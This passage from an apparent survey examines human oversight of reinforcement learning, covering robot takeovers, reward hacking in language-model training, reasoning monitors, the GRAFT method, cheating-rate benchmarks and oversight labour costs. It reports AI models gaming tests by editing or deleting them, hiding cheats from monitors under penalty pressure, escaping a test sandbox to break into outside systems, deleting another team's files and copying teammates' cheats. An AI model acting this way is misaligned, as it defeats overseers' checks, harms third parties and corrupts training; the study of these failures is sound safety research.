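The limit that human feedback sets on performance is also higher than it may seem, because it depends on what people can recognise rather than what they can do. A simulated robot learned backflips from raters' choices between pairs of clips. The raters had to tell a good flip from a bad one, but they did not need to know which joints to move. Their feedback would hold the robot back only if a better movement looked worse to them.

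The argument is strongest when human ratings make up the whole reward, or when a takeover is the only reward signal, as in RLIF. It is weaker for HIL-SERL, where an operator can keep the robot away from a good solution but doesn't reduce its reward if it gets there anyway.

Grounded rewards can fail too. The boat that circled for points was maximising a score that came straight from the game. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count as reward, so that people can correct a bad choice before it does much harm. They accept that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

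### When an unguided agent finds nothing

An agent has to succeed occasionally before it can learn to do better than a human. If a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding by accident on each attempt, it has about a 90% chance of earning no reward in 1,000 attempts. HIL-SERL's robots were in roughly this position when they trained without human help, and they didn't find even the ordinary solutions.

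Go avoids this problem. When two copies of a program play each other, one of them wins, even if both move at random, so the program can learn from every finished game. It can also play games much faster than a robot can practice. At 30 seconds per attempt, a robot would need more than four and a half years of continuous practice to match AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games. Success without human help in Go is therefore weak evidence about whether a robot should train alone.

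Research on robots supports the case for guidance. Zhao and colleagues point out that human takeovers give a robot experience of recovering from trouble, which it rarely gains by itself. *UniIntervene* concludes that the main problem in training on real machines is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. On that view, an operator mostly saves time, and a robot that explores more freely may only spend longer on unproductive attempts.

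A guided agent can also outperform its teacher. Mo and colleagues explain that the quality and coverage of corrections limit a policy that imitates them, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning can keep improving. Liu and colleagues' robot, for example, became faster than its demonstration, and the robots that Teegavarapu and colleagues studied settled on different grasps from those their supervisors preferred. But these improvements are modest, amounting to a shorter path to the same socket or a grasp from the other side, and they don't show that guided robots would find a solution as strange as walking on their elbows.

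*MInTRL* (2026) provides more direct evidence that intervention needn't narrow what an agent tries, although the agents are language models and the overseer is another program. The overseer corrects the model partway through its reasoning, then hands control back so that the model can explore its own ways of continuing. Models trained this way received more reward than models trained with GRPO, a common method without such corrections. They also kept a higher *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. A policy that picks each of two options half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that picks the same option 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits.

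The corrections helped most early in training and progressively less after that. The result is encouraging, but entropy measures how varied the model's word choices are. Because a model can phrase one solution in many ways, it can have higher entropy while finding fewer distinct solutions.

### The missing experiment

An experiment to settle whether human interruption makes agents miss good solutions would vary only how often or when a person interrupts, and then count the different good solutions the agents found. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. The comparisons in Go instead changed the training data, Lehman and Stanley changed the measure of success, and Farquhar and colleagues changed which rewards an action gets credit for.

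*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the nearest work on timing, reports that how well robots learn depends strongly on when people step in, particularly with HIL-SERL. When it was very uncertain what the robot should do, letting it explore within safe limits often worked better than frequent help. The researchers therefore wrote a procedure for their operator. After a severe departure from the task, the operator lets the robot explore until time runs out, and steps in early only if such departures keep happening. The researchers admit that nobody could follow the procedure strictly in practice.

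This advice comes from experience during the experiments, not from a controlled test. It concerns whether training succeeds, not how many kinds of solution it produces. Liu and colleagues switch off their automatic corrections partly because they expect constant intervention to reduce exploration, but they don't count solutions either.

Researchers could start with simulated tasks, which they can repeat easily and where an accident does no harm. The overseer could skip a random tenth of the planned interruptions, as AlphaGo Zero's designers did with resignations, and see how many of those attempts turn out well. This resembles Orseau and Armstrong's cap on the probability of interruption, but its purpose here is measurement. Skipping interruptions would reveal good attempts that the overseer was about to stop, but not solutions that the agent no longer tries because earlier interruptions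 have changed its policy. To find those, researchers would need to train separate agents without any interruptions.

They would also need a way to tell solutions apart. They could use Lehman and Stanley's distance between behaviours and check that each solution performs the task. Listing everything the uninterrupted agents found would reveal tactics that nobody had thought of, which the Space Invaders experiment could not do.

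Comparisons with few runs can also fail to detect a lost solution. If uninterrupted agents find a particular solution in one run out of ten, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all miss it (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and considerably more to show that interruption makes it rarer. Several of the robot comparisons described earlier trained each method only once or three times.

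## Observations from language-model training: where people still step in

People still intervene when a company trains a language model by reinforcement learning, but mostly by changing the scoring, the tasks or the whole run. The model makes many attempts at once and programs score most of them, whereas a robot's operator watches one arm make one attempt at a time.

### Why nobody watches each attempt

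In GRPO, the training method mentioned in the previous section, the model attempts each task several times. The training program then gives each attempt an advantage of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model writes eight programs, of which two pass their tests and earn 1 while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two successes get an advantage of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Nobody has to be present for this, and waiting for a person's verdict would leave expensive computers idle.

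The attempts can also be long. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes coding tests on one model, which could take up to 64 turns per task. A cheat might be a single altered line in one of those turns, and people can't read nearly as fast as the models write.

Interrupting a language model is usually less urgent than interrupting a robot, because the model's attempts take place in isolated software where a mistake does no damage. But the isolation can fail. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

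### A reward model in place of the rater

OpenAI later applied the idea behind the 2017 clip comparisons to text. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They trained a *reward model* to predict these choices, then used its score as the reward for training a summariser. People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

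The reward model substitutes for the person and has the same weakness as the Blocker in Road Runner. As the summariser moved further from its starting point, the reward model's score kept rising, but people liked the summaries more at first and then less.

To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score r:

r − β · ln(P_new / P_start)

P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the same summary. If β is 0.05 and the trained model is a thousand times as likely as the starting model to write a summary, that summary loses about 0.35 points. The penalty works rather like the fence around human actions in *ReF-HIL*. It holds the model close to its starting behaviour, which keeps it away from summaries that the reward model misjudges but also discourages good summaries that the starting model would almost never write.

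Paid raters were still part of the process in 2025, when Anthropic's account of training Claude 4 included a section on crowd workers. People can also intervene before reinforcement learning begins, by choosing the example answers that a model first learns to imitate. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* concludes that this stage is a particularly effective place to change behaviour in Google's Gemini models.

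### Reading samples and repairing tasks

People can read a sample of attempts to check an automatic monitor that reads the rest. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, does this when it tests finished models for cheating. Its monitor is a language model that reads each attempt in full, including the written reasoning, and labels any action that breaks the rules. The institute's researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then measured how many cheats it missed, using examples that people had found by hand. They treat their cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cheats.

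Reading a model's attempts can also show that the task is faulty. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in which a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alarm. Nothing leaked, and the institute tightened its security.

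An impossible task would do more harm in training, because only attempts that cheat could earn a reward. If one of eight attempts cheats and earns 1 while seven honest attempts earn 0, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6. That is more than the two honest successes got in the earlier example, because GRPO gives rarer successes a larger advantage. If a person finds and repairs the task, later attempts at it no longer reinforce that cheating.

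Some faults are in the tests that score the work. *Steering RL Training* lists earlier experiments in which models passed by editing the expected answers, changing what "equal" means in the program, or deleting the tests. Making the test files read-only would stop models from editing the answers or deleting the tests, but probably not from changing what "equal" means.

### Penalties that teach a model to keep quiet

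Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that reading this reasoning could be far more effective than looking at actions and answers alone. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, mild training pressure produced agents that were more capable and better behaved. Under stronger pressure, agents learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning.

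An agent penalised for reasoning about a cheat can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by leaving the cheat out of its written reasoning. If the cheat still earns its reward, training favours the second.

Google estimated how training affects written reasoning by analysing an existing small run that was not part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the course of training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that go with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

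If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, silent cheats became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. A developer who looked only for suspicious words would have thought the model was improving when it was cheating more.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, and mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the other run. Each condition had only one small run, so the exact percentages could easily have been different.

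### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Learning to cheat on programming tests can affect what a model does elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's main study of this, examined models that learned to cheat in the kind of training the company uses for its products. Ward and colleagues cite it as evidence that this habit can generalise to deception and research sabotage.

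In a second Anthropic study, from August 2026, researchers trained a version of Claude to seek reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite it as an example of a model carrying out cyberattacks on its own. Because the researchers deliberately trained the model to seek reward, the study shows that such behavior is possible but not how often ordinary training leads to it.

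If these findings hold more widely, an overseer who ignores a harmless-looking cheat takes a larger risk than it appears. The circling boat learned a bad way to play one game, but a language model uses the same network for programming, conversation and research, so what it learns in one task can affect the others.

One countermeasure MacDiarmid and colleagues tested is *inoculation prompting*. Developers tell the model during training that the cheat is acceptable, then remove that instruction before release. The model has less to learn from a rewarded cheat because the instruction already made cheating likely. In the experiments described below, Ward and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced learned cheating but did not eliminate it.

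### GRAFT: storing the cheating where it can be removed

Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which uses a monitor without letting it affect the reward. It relies on the way a network learns. After a batch of attempts, the training program calculates a *gradient*, which gives the small change to each of the network's parameters that would make the rewarded behaviour more likely. GRAFT controls which parameters may change:

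1. The researchers freeze the original model and add two sets of new parameters throughout the network, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. The model attempts tasks with both adapters switched on, and keeps whatever reward it earns, even by cheating.
3. A monitor flags attempts that it recognises as cheating. These update only the forget adapter, at double strength, while all other attempts update both adapters.
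4. The model also practises with only the retain adapter on, usually on different tasks that don't allow cheating.
5. After training, the researchers remove the forget adapter.

The model gains nothing by getting past the monitor, because a flagged attempt earns as much as an unflagged one.

#### The arithmetic experiment

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It received a list of numbers and had to combine them into an expression with a given value. The model returned a solution and a program to test it, and earned the full reward if the solution passed, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number is used once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor caught every cheat of the first kind and none of the other two kinds.

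To make sure the model would come across cheating during training, the researchers first taught it from examples that included some. It started out cheating on 4.7% of attempts.

| Method | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| No intervention | On most attempts, by replacing the test |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | Never by replacing the test, but about 26% of attempts removed the rule |
| Two adapters, both updated by every attempt, one removed | About 22% |
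| GRAFT before removing the forget adapter | Up to 38%, by replacing the test |
| GRAFT after removing it | Close to zero for every kind of cheating |

Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer with only this monitor would have seen detected cheats fall to zero and might have concluded that the model was honest.

On a version of the task that made cheating impossible, the GRAFT model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Without intervention, two of three training runs collapsed, and the models became far worse at solving problems without cheating than at the start. Unchecked cheating can therefore also prevent a model from learning the intended skill.

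#### Why the penalty pushed the model towards other cheats

A second set of experiments used SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, in six toy tasks. In one, the model answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" each added 0.1. The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". The penalty made "A banana is actually yellow" a bad answer, but "A banana is indeed yellow" still earned 1.1, and the model learned to say "indeed" every time. Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them also left the undetected cheating in place.

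In the arithmetic task, GRAFT seems to have prevented this by leaving the detected cheat available. An attempt's advantage depends on how the rest of its group did. If seven of eight attempts already earn full reward by replacing the test, an eighth that removes the rule does no better, so its advantage is no larger than theirs. If a penalty eliminates the first cheat and most honest attempts fail, an attempt that succeeds by removing the rule gets a large advantage.

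When an overseer blocks one bad solution, this also changes which others the agent is likely to find, as in Road Runner. GRAFT avoids pushing the model to look for misbehavior the monitor misses, but it lets the model misbehave throughout training. That may be acceptable in isolated software, but not for a car or a robot arm.

This explanation doesn't cover every result, because in some of the toy tasks the model kept using undetected cheats throughout training, and GRAFT still removed them. Ward and colleagues suggest two other mechanisms. The forget adapter may make undetected cheats so likely that the retain adapter has little left to learn from them. It may also absorb most of each update because it already contains features related to cheating. They consider their evidence for both limited.

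#### A larger model, and what GRAFT costs

The largest experiment involved no reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B learned to imitate recorded programming sessions, half of which contained cheating. The researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions, as if a monitor had missed the rest. When told to subvert the intended solution on 99 new tasks, the trained model never cheated. The untrained model cheated on roughly 30% of the tasks, as did a model trained only on the sessions without cheating.

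A model that cheated in none of 99 tasks could have a true cheating rate of up to about 3%, and the researchers trained only one model per method. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had cheating rates below about 5%, too close together to rank. Ward and colleagues note that a model that refuses to cheat when told to is failing to follow instructions, which may not be what a developer wants.

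Models trained with GRAFT often did worse at the intended task than models trained with a penalty. In some settings the model learned to cheat on every attempt, so it had no honest successes to learn from. The forget adapter may also learn useful skills, which the model then loses when the adapter is removed. The method fails if what the forget adapter learns from detected cheats doesn't carry over to undetected ones.

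A monitor can also flag an honest but unusual method by mistake. A penalty then teaches the model to avoid that method. GRAFT lets the model use it during training but stores what the model learned from the flagged attempts in the part that developers later remove. Either approach may lose the method, but with GRAFT a person could still find it in the training records and restore it. Ward and colleagues did not test the effect of false alarms, because their monitors' only errors were missed cheats.

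Their reinforcement learning experiments also used simple rules as monitors, and the model completed each task in a single answer. They chose tasks where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in ordinary training.

### How often finished models still cheat

Developers have good reason to remove cheating before they release a model, so tests of released models give some idea of what remains. The security start-up Gray Swan included one such test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted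 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

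Every model in the table cheated at least occasionally, so today's training has not eliminated degenerate solutions. Cheating rates vary enough between models to suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce them. But the test can't show which intervention was responsible, because the companies' models, data and training methods all differ.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. 茄子 reports that in July 2026 UK AISI found that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 cybersecurity tests (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). Two Anthropic models did so less often, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Gray Swan's results show the reverse order, although they cover newer models and different tasks.

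According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, the model cheated in 37.5% of attempts at programming problems with no honest solution. Telling it not to cheat lowered the rate to 20.0%. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the same instruction lowered the rate only from 45.0% to 37.5%. A clear instruction is perhaps the easiest intervention, but neither model stopped cheating entirely when given one.

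Tests of single agents may also understate how often agents cheat when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected.

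Those agents were not learning by reinforcement, so the result concerns what they read rather than how developers trained them. It still matters for overseeing a team of agents, because a rejected attempt that stays in the shared record can serve as an example to the rest of the team. A takeover ended the mistake in the robot experiments, but here an overseer would do better to remove the rejected attempt than to mark it as wrong.

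### Stopped runs and what outsiders cannot see

Pausing a run sets a laboratory back more than any other form of interruption, because it halts the good learning along with the bad. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a 2026 commentary, reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of the behaviour its models were learning from the training data. It also mentions a planned review by METR, an independent evaluator, of three incidents in which a Claude model began attacking outside systems during a test.

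The report of the pause omits most of the details needed to judge it: how many runs it affected, how long they were paused, whether training resumed from an earlier saved copy, and what the staff changed in between. Outsiders also can't tell how common such pauses are, because they learn only of those that someone chooses to mention. They know how Google's small run turned out because the company analysed it and published the results.

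This makes the cheating rates harder to interpret. If half of a company's training runs produced a model that cheats badly, and the staff noticed every time and started again, all its released models would look honest. Someone who saw only those models would credit the training method for what the restarts had achieved. Outsiders also couldn't count the computer time and staff hours used on the discarded runs.

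When staff stop a run because a model is behaving oddly, they also can't tell whether the behaviour would have led to a good solution. A laboratory could find out by copying the model at that point and letting the copy continue training in isolation, much as AlphaGo Zero's designers checked its resignations by having some games played to the end.

Independent testers don't see the training either. InternetUA notes that most public safety data comes from developers' own evaluations, and Gray Swan's tracker starts covering a model only once it is finished. Yet 茄子 reports that UK AISI's researchers believe how much a model cheats depends largely on the specific techniques used to train it.

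## Labour accounts: what human oversight costs and how it might be cut

Saunders and colleagues recorded how many hours of human labour their Atari experiments took, a figure outsiders can't work out for an AI company's training runs. They used these hours to derive a formula for how long a person must watch an agent before a Blocker can take over.

### The human-time formula

The overseer judges every observation, meaning each picture from the game together with the action the agent proposes. The time this takes is the number of observations multiplied by the average time per judgement, t. Most observations are safe, so the Blocker has to wait for examples of attempted catastrophes. If one observation in ρ is an attempted catastrophe and the Blocker needs N of them, the person has to judge ρ × N observations:

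human time = t × ρ × N

In Pong, each human judgement took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such attempts. The human labour therefore came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Faster judgements can save only a limited amount of time, because Saunders and colleagues put the fastest human judgement at about 0.1 seconds. Xu and colleagues reached that speed in their puck and walker tasks, where the person only had to recognise contact with an obstacle. At that speed the Pong labelling would have taken 33 minutes. The other two numbers can vary much more. The Pong Blocker needed only 120 catastrophes because "too close to the bottom" is a simple rule, and a rule with more exceptions would need more examples.

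Sharing a Blocker among several agents also reduces the human time needed per agent. The Pong Blocker worked on agents that weren't used to train it, so twenty agents could have shared it, with about 13 minutes of human time for each.

### Why a safer agent costs more to oversee

Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations. Suppose the researchers had started with an agent that already had learned this in a similar game, but still wanted a Blocker in case the lesson didn't carry over. The formula then gives 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds of human labour, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

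The Blocker needs the same 120 examples from either agent, but the cautious agent takes far longer to supply them. The beginner attempted a catastrophe about every two minutes, while the cautious agent would do so once in 22 hours of watching, and few people could stay alert for that long. An agent that learns quickly causes the same problem, because it soon stops making the mistakes the Blocker has to learn from.

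Oversight also takes more labour when the danger is hard to reach. Saunders and colleagues considered treating every fatal fall from a ledge in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as a catastrophe. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and the researchers estimated that overseeing this would take at least a year. The work would take 2,800 hours, or about 350 eight-hour days, at 0.1 seconds per frame, and two and a half years without a break at the Pong speed.

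One remedy is to make the agent seek out catastrophes early, while the overseer is watching. Saunders and colleagues suggest agents that explore aggressively at first, or that practise finding catastrophes in a simulator. The overseer has to block the same number of attempts whether they come early or are spread out, but is more likely to catch them when they come every few minutes. However, the agent must then unlearn the habit, and the overseer's veto has to work every time. If the overseer misses one attempt in a hundred, 120 attempts will lead to about one accident.

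Saunders and colleagues also suggest having people explain what made an action catastrophic. Each label would take longer, but the Blocker might need fewer. They did not test either idea.

### Reading a language model's attempts

The same arithmetic gives a rough cost for having people read every attempt a language model makes in training. Suppose, for illustration, that a run contains a million attempts and a person needs five minutes to judge each one. Judging them all would take about 83,000 hours, or 42 people working full time for a year. At an assumed $40 an hour, that would cost $3.3 million. A large company could pay this, but even with 1,000 people the work would take two working weeks.

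Reading 1% of the million attempts would take 833 hours. If one attempt in 1,000 contained a certain cheat, the sample would include about ten examples. If only ten of all the attempts contained it, the sample would have a 90% chance of missing them all.

Automatic monitors can read every attempt, but a monitor that learns from human labels has the same problem as the Blocker. If it needs 120 examples of a cheat that occurs in one attempt in 1,000, people reading attempts at random would take 10,000 hours to find them. If developers made the cheat ten times rarer, the search would take 100,000 hours.

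### Calling the person only when needed

Watching an agent continuously wastes a person's time if the agent rarely needs help. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) had the program decide when to call the person. Their robot learned by imitation, so it didn't explore as a reinforcement learning agent does.

ThriftyDAgger requests human help when a situation is new or risky. It detects new situations by training several copies of the policy on different samples of the person's examples and measuring how much their proposed actions disagree. It detects risk with a critic that estimates the discounted probability of reaching the goal. The risk check is useful in familiar situations with little room for error, such as fitting a ring over a peg.

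The program calls the supervisor when a situation is too new or too risky. The supervisor sets a budget for these calls, such as 1% of steps, and the program chooses the threshold for each check so that 1% of past situations exceed it. Because the two checks have separate thresholds, total calls can exceed the budget. In the main experiment, new situations triggered calls on 1.15% of steps and risky ones on 0.79%. Once called, the supervisor keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the supervisor's and the risk is below the median for past situations.

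Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

burden = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of calls, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the number of actions the person takes per call. They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. HG-DAgger, one of the methods they compared it with, relies on a person who watches throughout and decides when to step in.

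| Method | Calls or takeovers per successful training attempt | Human actions per successful training attempt | Final success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

With ThriftyDAgger, the person stepped in less often than with HG-DAgger but did twice as much steering. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if each switch counts as more than about 38 steps. The formula leaves out the time spent watching, though. A successful HG-DAgger attempt lasted about 117 steps, and the person had to watch all of them, so most of ThriftyDAgger's saving comes from letting the person look away.

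Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once. Under the methods in which robots called for help, participants could play a card-matching game between calls. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 under both HG-DAgger and the next best method in which robots called for help. Participants also found 58% more matching cards with ThriftyDAgger than with the latter. Even so, they spent about half of the session steering a robot (179 of 350 steps). At that rate, supervising six robots would take up the whole session.

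In reinforcement learning, a program that calls a person whenever something new happens could suppress novel solutions, because it directs interruptions to the moments when the agent may be discovering a method nobody foresaw. Exploration also keeps producing new situations, so the program would call often.

A fixed budget for calling a human can force a program to let dangerous situations pass. If 3% of situations are dangerous and the program may call on only 1% of steps, it can't call for most of the dangerous ones. Saunders and colleagues point out that a program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. An agent in CoinRun asked for help only after it had passed the coin, which shows how hard this is.

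The person doesn't have to be on call in environments where the agent can safely do something else while it waits for a decision. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the program could block any action that seems to lead somewhere new and send it to a person to judge later. This delays a good new method but doesn't rule it out, provided the person recognises that it is good.

### One team for many robots

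If many robots share a policy, a correction to one of them can improve them all. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how a small team should divide its time among such a fleet. They again used imitation learning. Their measure, *return on human effort*, is

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total time spent helping),

where M is the number of supervisors and N the number of robots. Suppose 10 supervisors help 100 robots complete 1,000 tasks, worth 1 point each, and spend 100 units of time helping. The return is 0.1 × 1,000 / 101 ≈ 1. If the robots complete as many tasks with half the help, it rises to about 2.

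This measure is fair when the team size stays the same, but it is a poor guide to wages. It counts the time supervisors spend helping but not the time they spend waiting for calls. Hiring ten more supervisors who never help would double the return, because M, the number of supervisors, is in the numerator.

The new method first helps robots that are stuck, then those whose policy is uncertain, then those likely to get stuck soon. Early in training, though, it leaves stuck robots idle, because resetting a robot that will soon fall again teaches it nothing. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the comparison methods.

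Choosing carefully which robots to help made good use of the supervisors during training, but the advantage was smaller in the final policies and didn't hold on every task. Hoque and colleagues tested these policies for a further 10,000 steps, in which supervisors only reset stuck robots. On the humanoid walking task, robots trained with the new method succeeded 771 times, compared with 746 for those trained with randomly assigned help. On a task where a robot hand had to turn a cube, random help led to more successes (7,360 against 6,033).

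The researchers also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. On the two walking tasks, 10 supervisors gave the highest return, and 50 achieved little more than 25 supervisors did. A single supervisor spent the whole time resetting robots and still fell behind. In testing, humanoids trained only on recorded examples needed about 11,900 resets in 10,000 steps, but each reset takes five steps, so one person could do at most 2,000.

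The supervisors in these simulations were programs that detected everything and switched between robots without delay. In a physical test, two of the researchers helped four robot arms push blocks, and the new method's advantage was small. One reason may be that people choose freely between equally good actions, which makes the robot's policy uncertain even when the robot doesn't need help.

Sharing a policy also spreads the effects of bad supervision. If one supervisor teaches a robot to avoid a good but odd-looking method, the whole fleet learns to avoid it. Fleet-DAgger's robots were unlikely to discover such a method, because they learned only from their supervisors' actions.

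### One demonstration in place of an operator

Liu and colleagues' one-demonstration system, AutoSERL, replaces the live operator with rules. A person records the task once and marks two points on the recording: a safe place to retreat to, and a place where the held object is in stable contact with its target. Three mechanisms then guide the robot:

1. A window slides along the demonstration as the attempt proceeds. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, the program moves the gripper to within 5 millimetres of it.
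2. If the gripper has made almost no progress for 20 steps near the target, the program takes it back to the safe point and replays the demonstration from there to the contact point.
3. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program switches off all guidance for the rest of training.

Liu and colleagues compared AutoSERL with HIL-SERL, which had a live operator and 20 demonstrations. They measured the shortest training time after which each policy succeeded in all 50 tests without help.

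| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB connector | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a coat hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

AutoSERL was faster on three tasks and equally fast on two, and it took 154 minutes in total, compared with 237. Given the same time as AutoSERL, an agent with 20 demonstrations and no guidance did much worse. It succeeded in 20 of 50 tests with the USB connector, 6 of 50 with the tape, and none on the other four tasks.

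With AutoSERL, nobody has to steer the arm or decide when to take over. Someone still has to mark each success by hand and find the two points by replaying the demonstration on the robot.

#### What each mechanism contributes

Liu and colleagues removed the mechanisms one at a time. Without the sliding window, the robot took longer to reach 100% success on the plug and USB tasks. Removing the retreat showed that partial oversight can be worse than none. The robot did worse than the unguided agent because the window sometimes led the gripper into positions where it was likely to get stuck, and nothing then freed it.

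On the drawer task, the robot did worse if the program kept guiding it throughout, but also if the guidance stopped too early. Stopping after an attempt with fewer than 50 interventions led to worse performance than waiting for an attempt with fewer than ten.

The researchers also varied how far the gripper could stray before the program stepped in. On the plug task, a limit of 2 centimetres worked better than 5 millimetres or 4 centimetres. With the narrowest limit, the program interrupted the robot so often that it explored too little, and with the widest, the program gave it too little help. This is one of the few direct tests of how often to interrupt a learning robot, although a program rather than a person did the interrupting, and the researchers measured success rather than the variety of solutions.

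#### Whether the robot improved on its demonstration

The plug policy found a shorter path than its demonstration, but it had little chance to find a very different one. While the guidance was on, the program pulled the gripper back whenever it moved too far from the demonstration. The set-up also kept the gripper within 3 centimetres of its starting position in each sideways direction, so it could not have taken a distant route even without guidance.

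The plug's starting position was fixed in the main experiments, but in a separate test Liu and colleagues varied it by up to 3 centimetres in each direction. AutoSERL again did better than the unguided agent. However, the guidance stayed on throughout training, so there is no evidence on how well switching it off works when the starting position varies.

### Programs that learn when to intervene

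AutoSERL's rules cover only the kinds of trouble its designers expected. *UniIntervene*, whose system learned from earlier human interventions, is more flexible. It estimates the value V of the robot's situation on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates a risk score from the last eight steps:

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, so the most recent changes count most. If the value has stayed at 0.3 for eight steps, the score is about +0.02. If it has risen to 0.3 by 0.01 per step, the score is about −0.02. A network learns to predict this score, and the system takes over when the prediction reaches zero. In effect, the robot continues as long as its recent progress averages at least 0.005 per step, a pace that would complete the whole task in 200 steps.

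The paper reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and an 8.6% higher success rate, both as relative changes. With 20 tests on each of five tasks, the higher success rate amounts to 88 successes instead of 81, which could easily be due to chance. The reduction in human control is much larger and appeared on all five tasks.

The 57% figure excludes the work done beforehand. The system needs recordings of successes and failures to learn its value estimates. It also needs a store of 120 to 240 states per task to steer the robot towards. If an earlier project produced the recordings, they add little work. For a new task, someone has to supervise the robot while it makes them.

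The value estimates may also discourage novel solutions. To prevent overconfidence, training lowers the estimated value of situations that the recordings don't cover. If a robot left the familiar route for a better one, the estimated value could therefore fall and the system would steer the robot back, whereas a human operator could look at the robot and decide to wait.

#### Nearly eliminating human control

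*UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, compared four systems on five tasks with one robot arm.

| System | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
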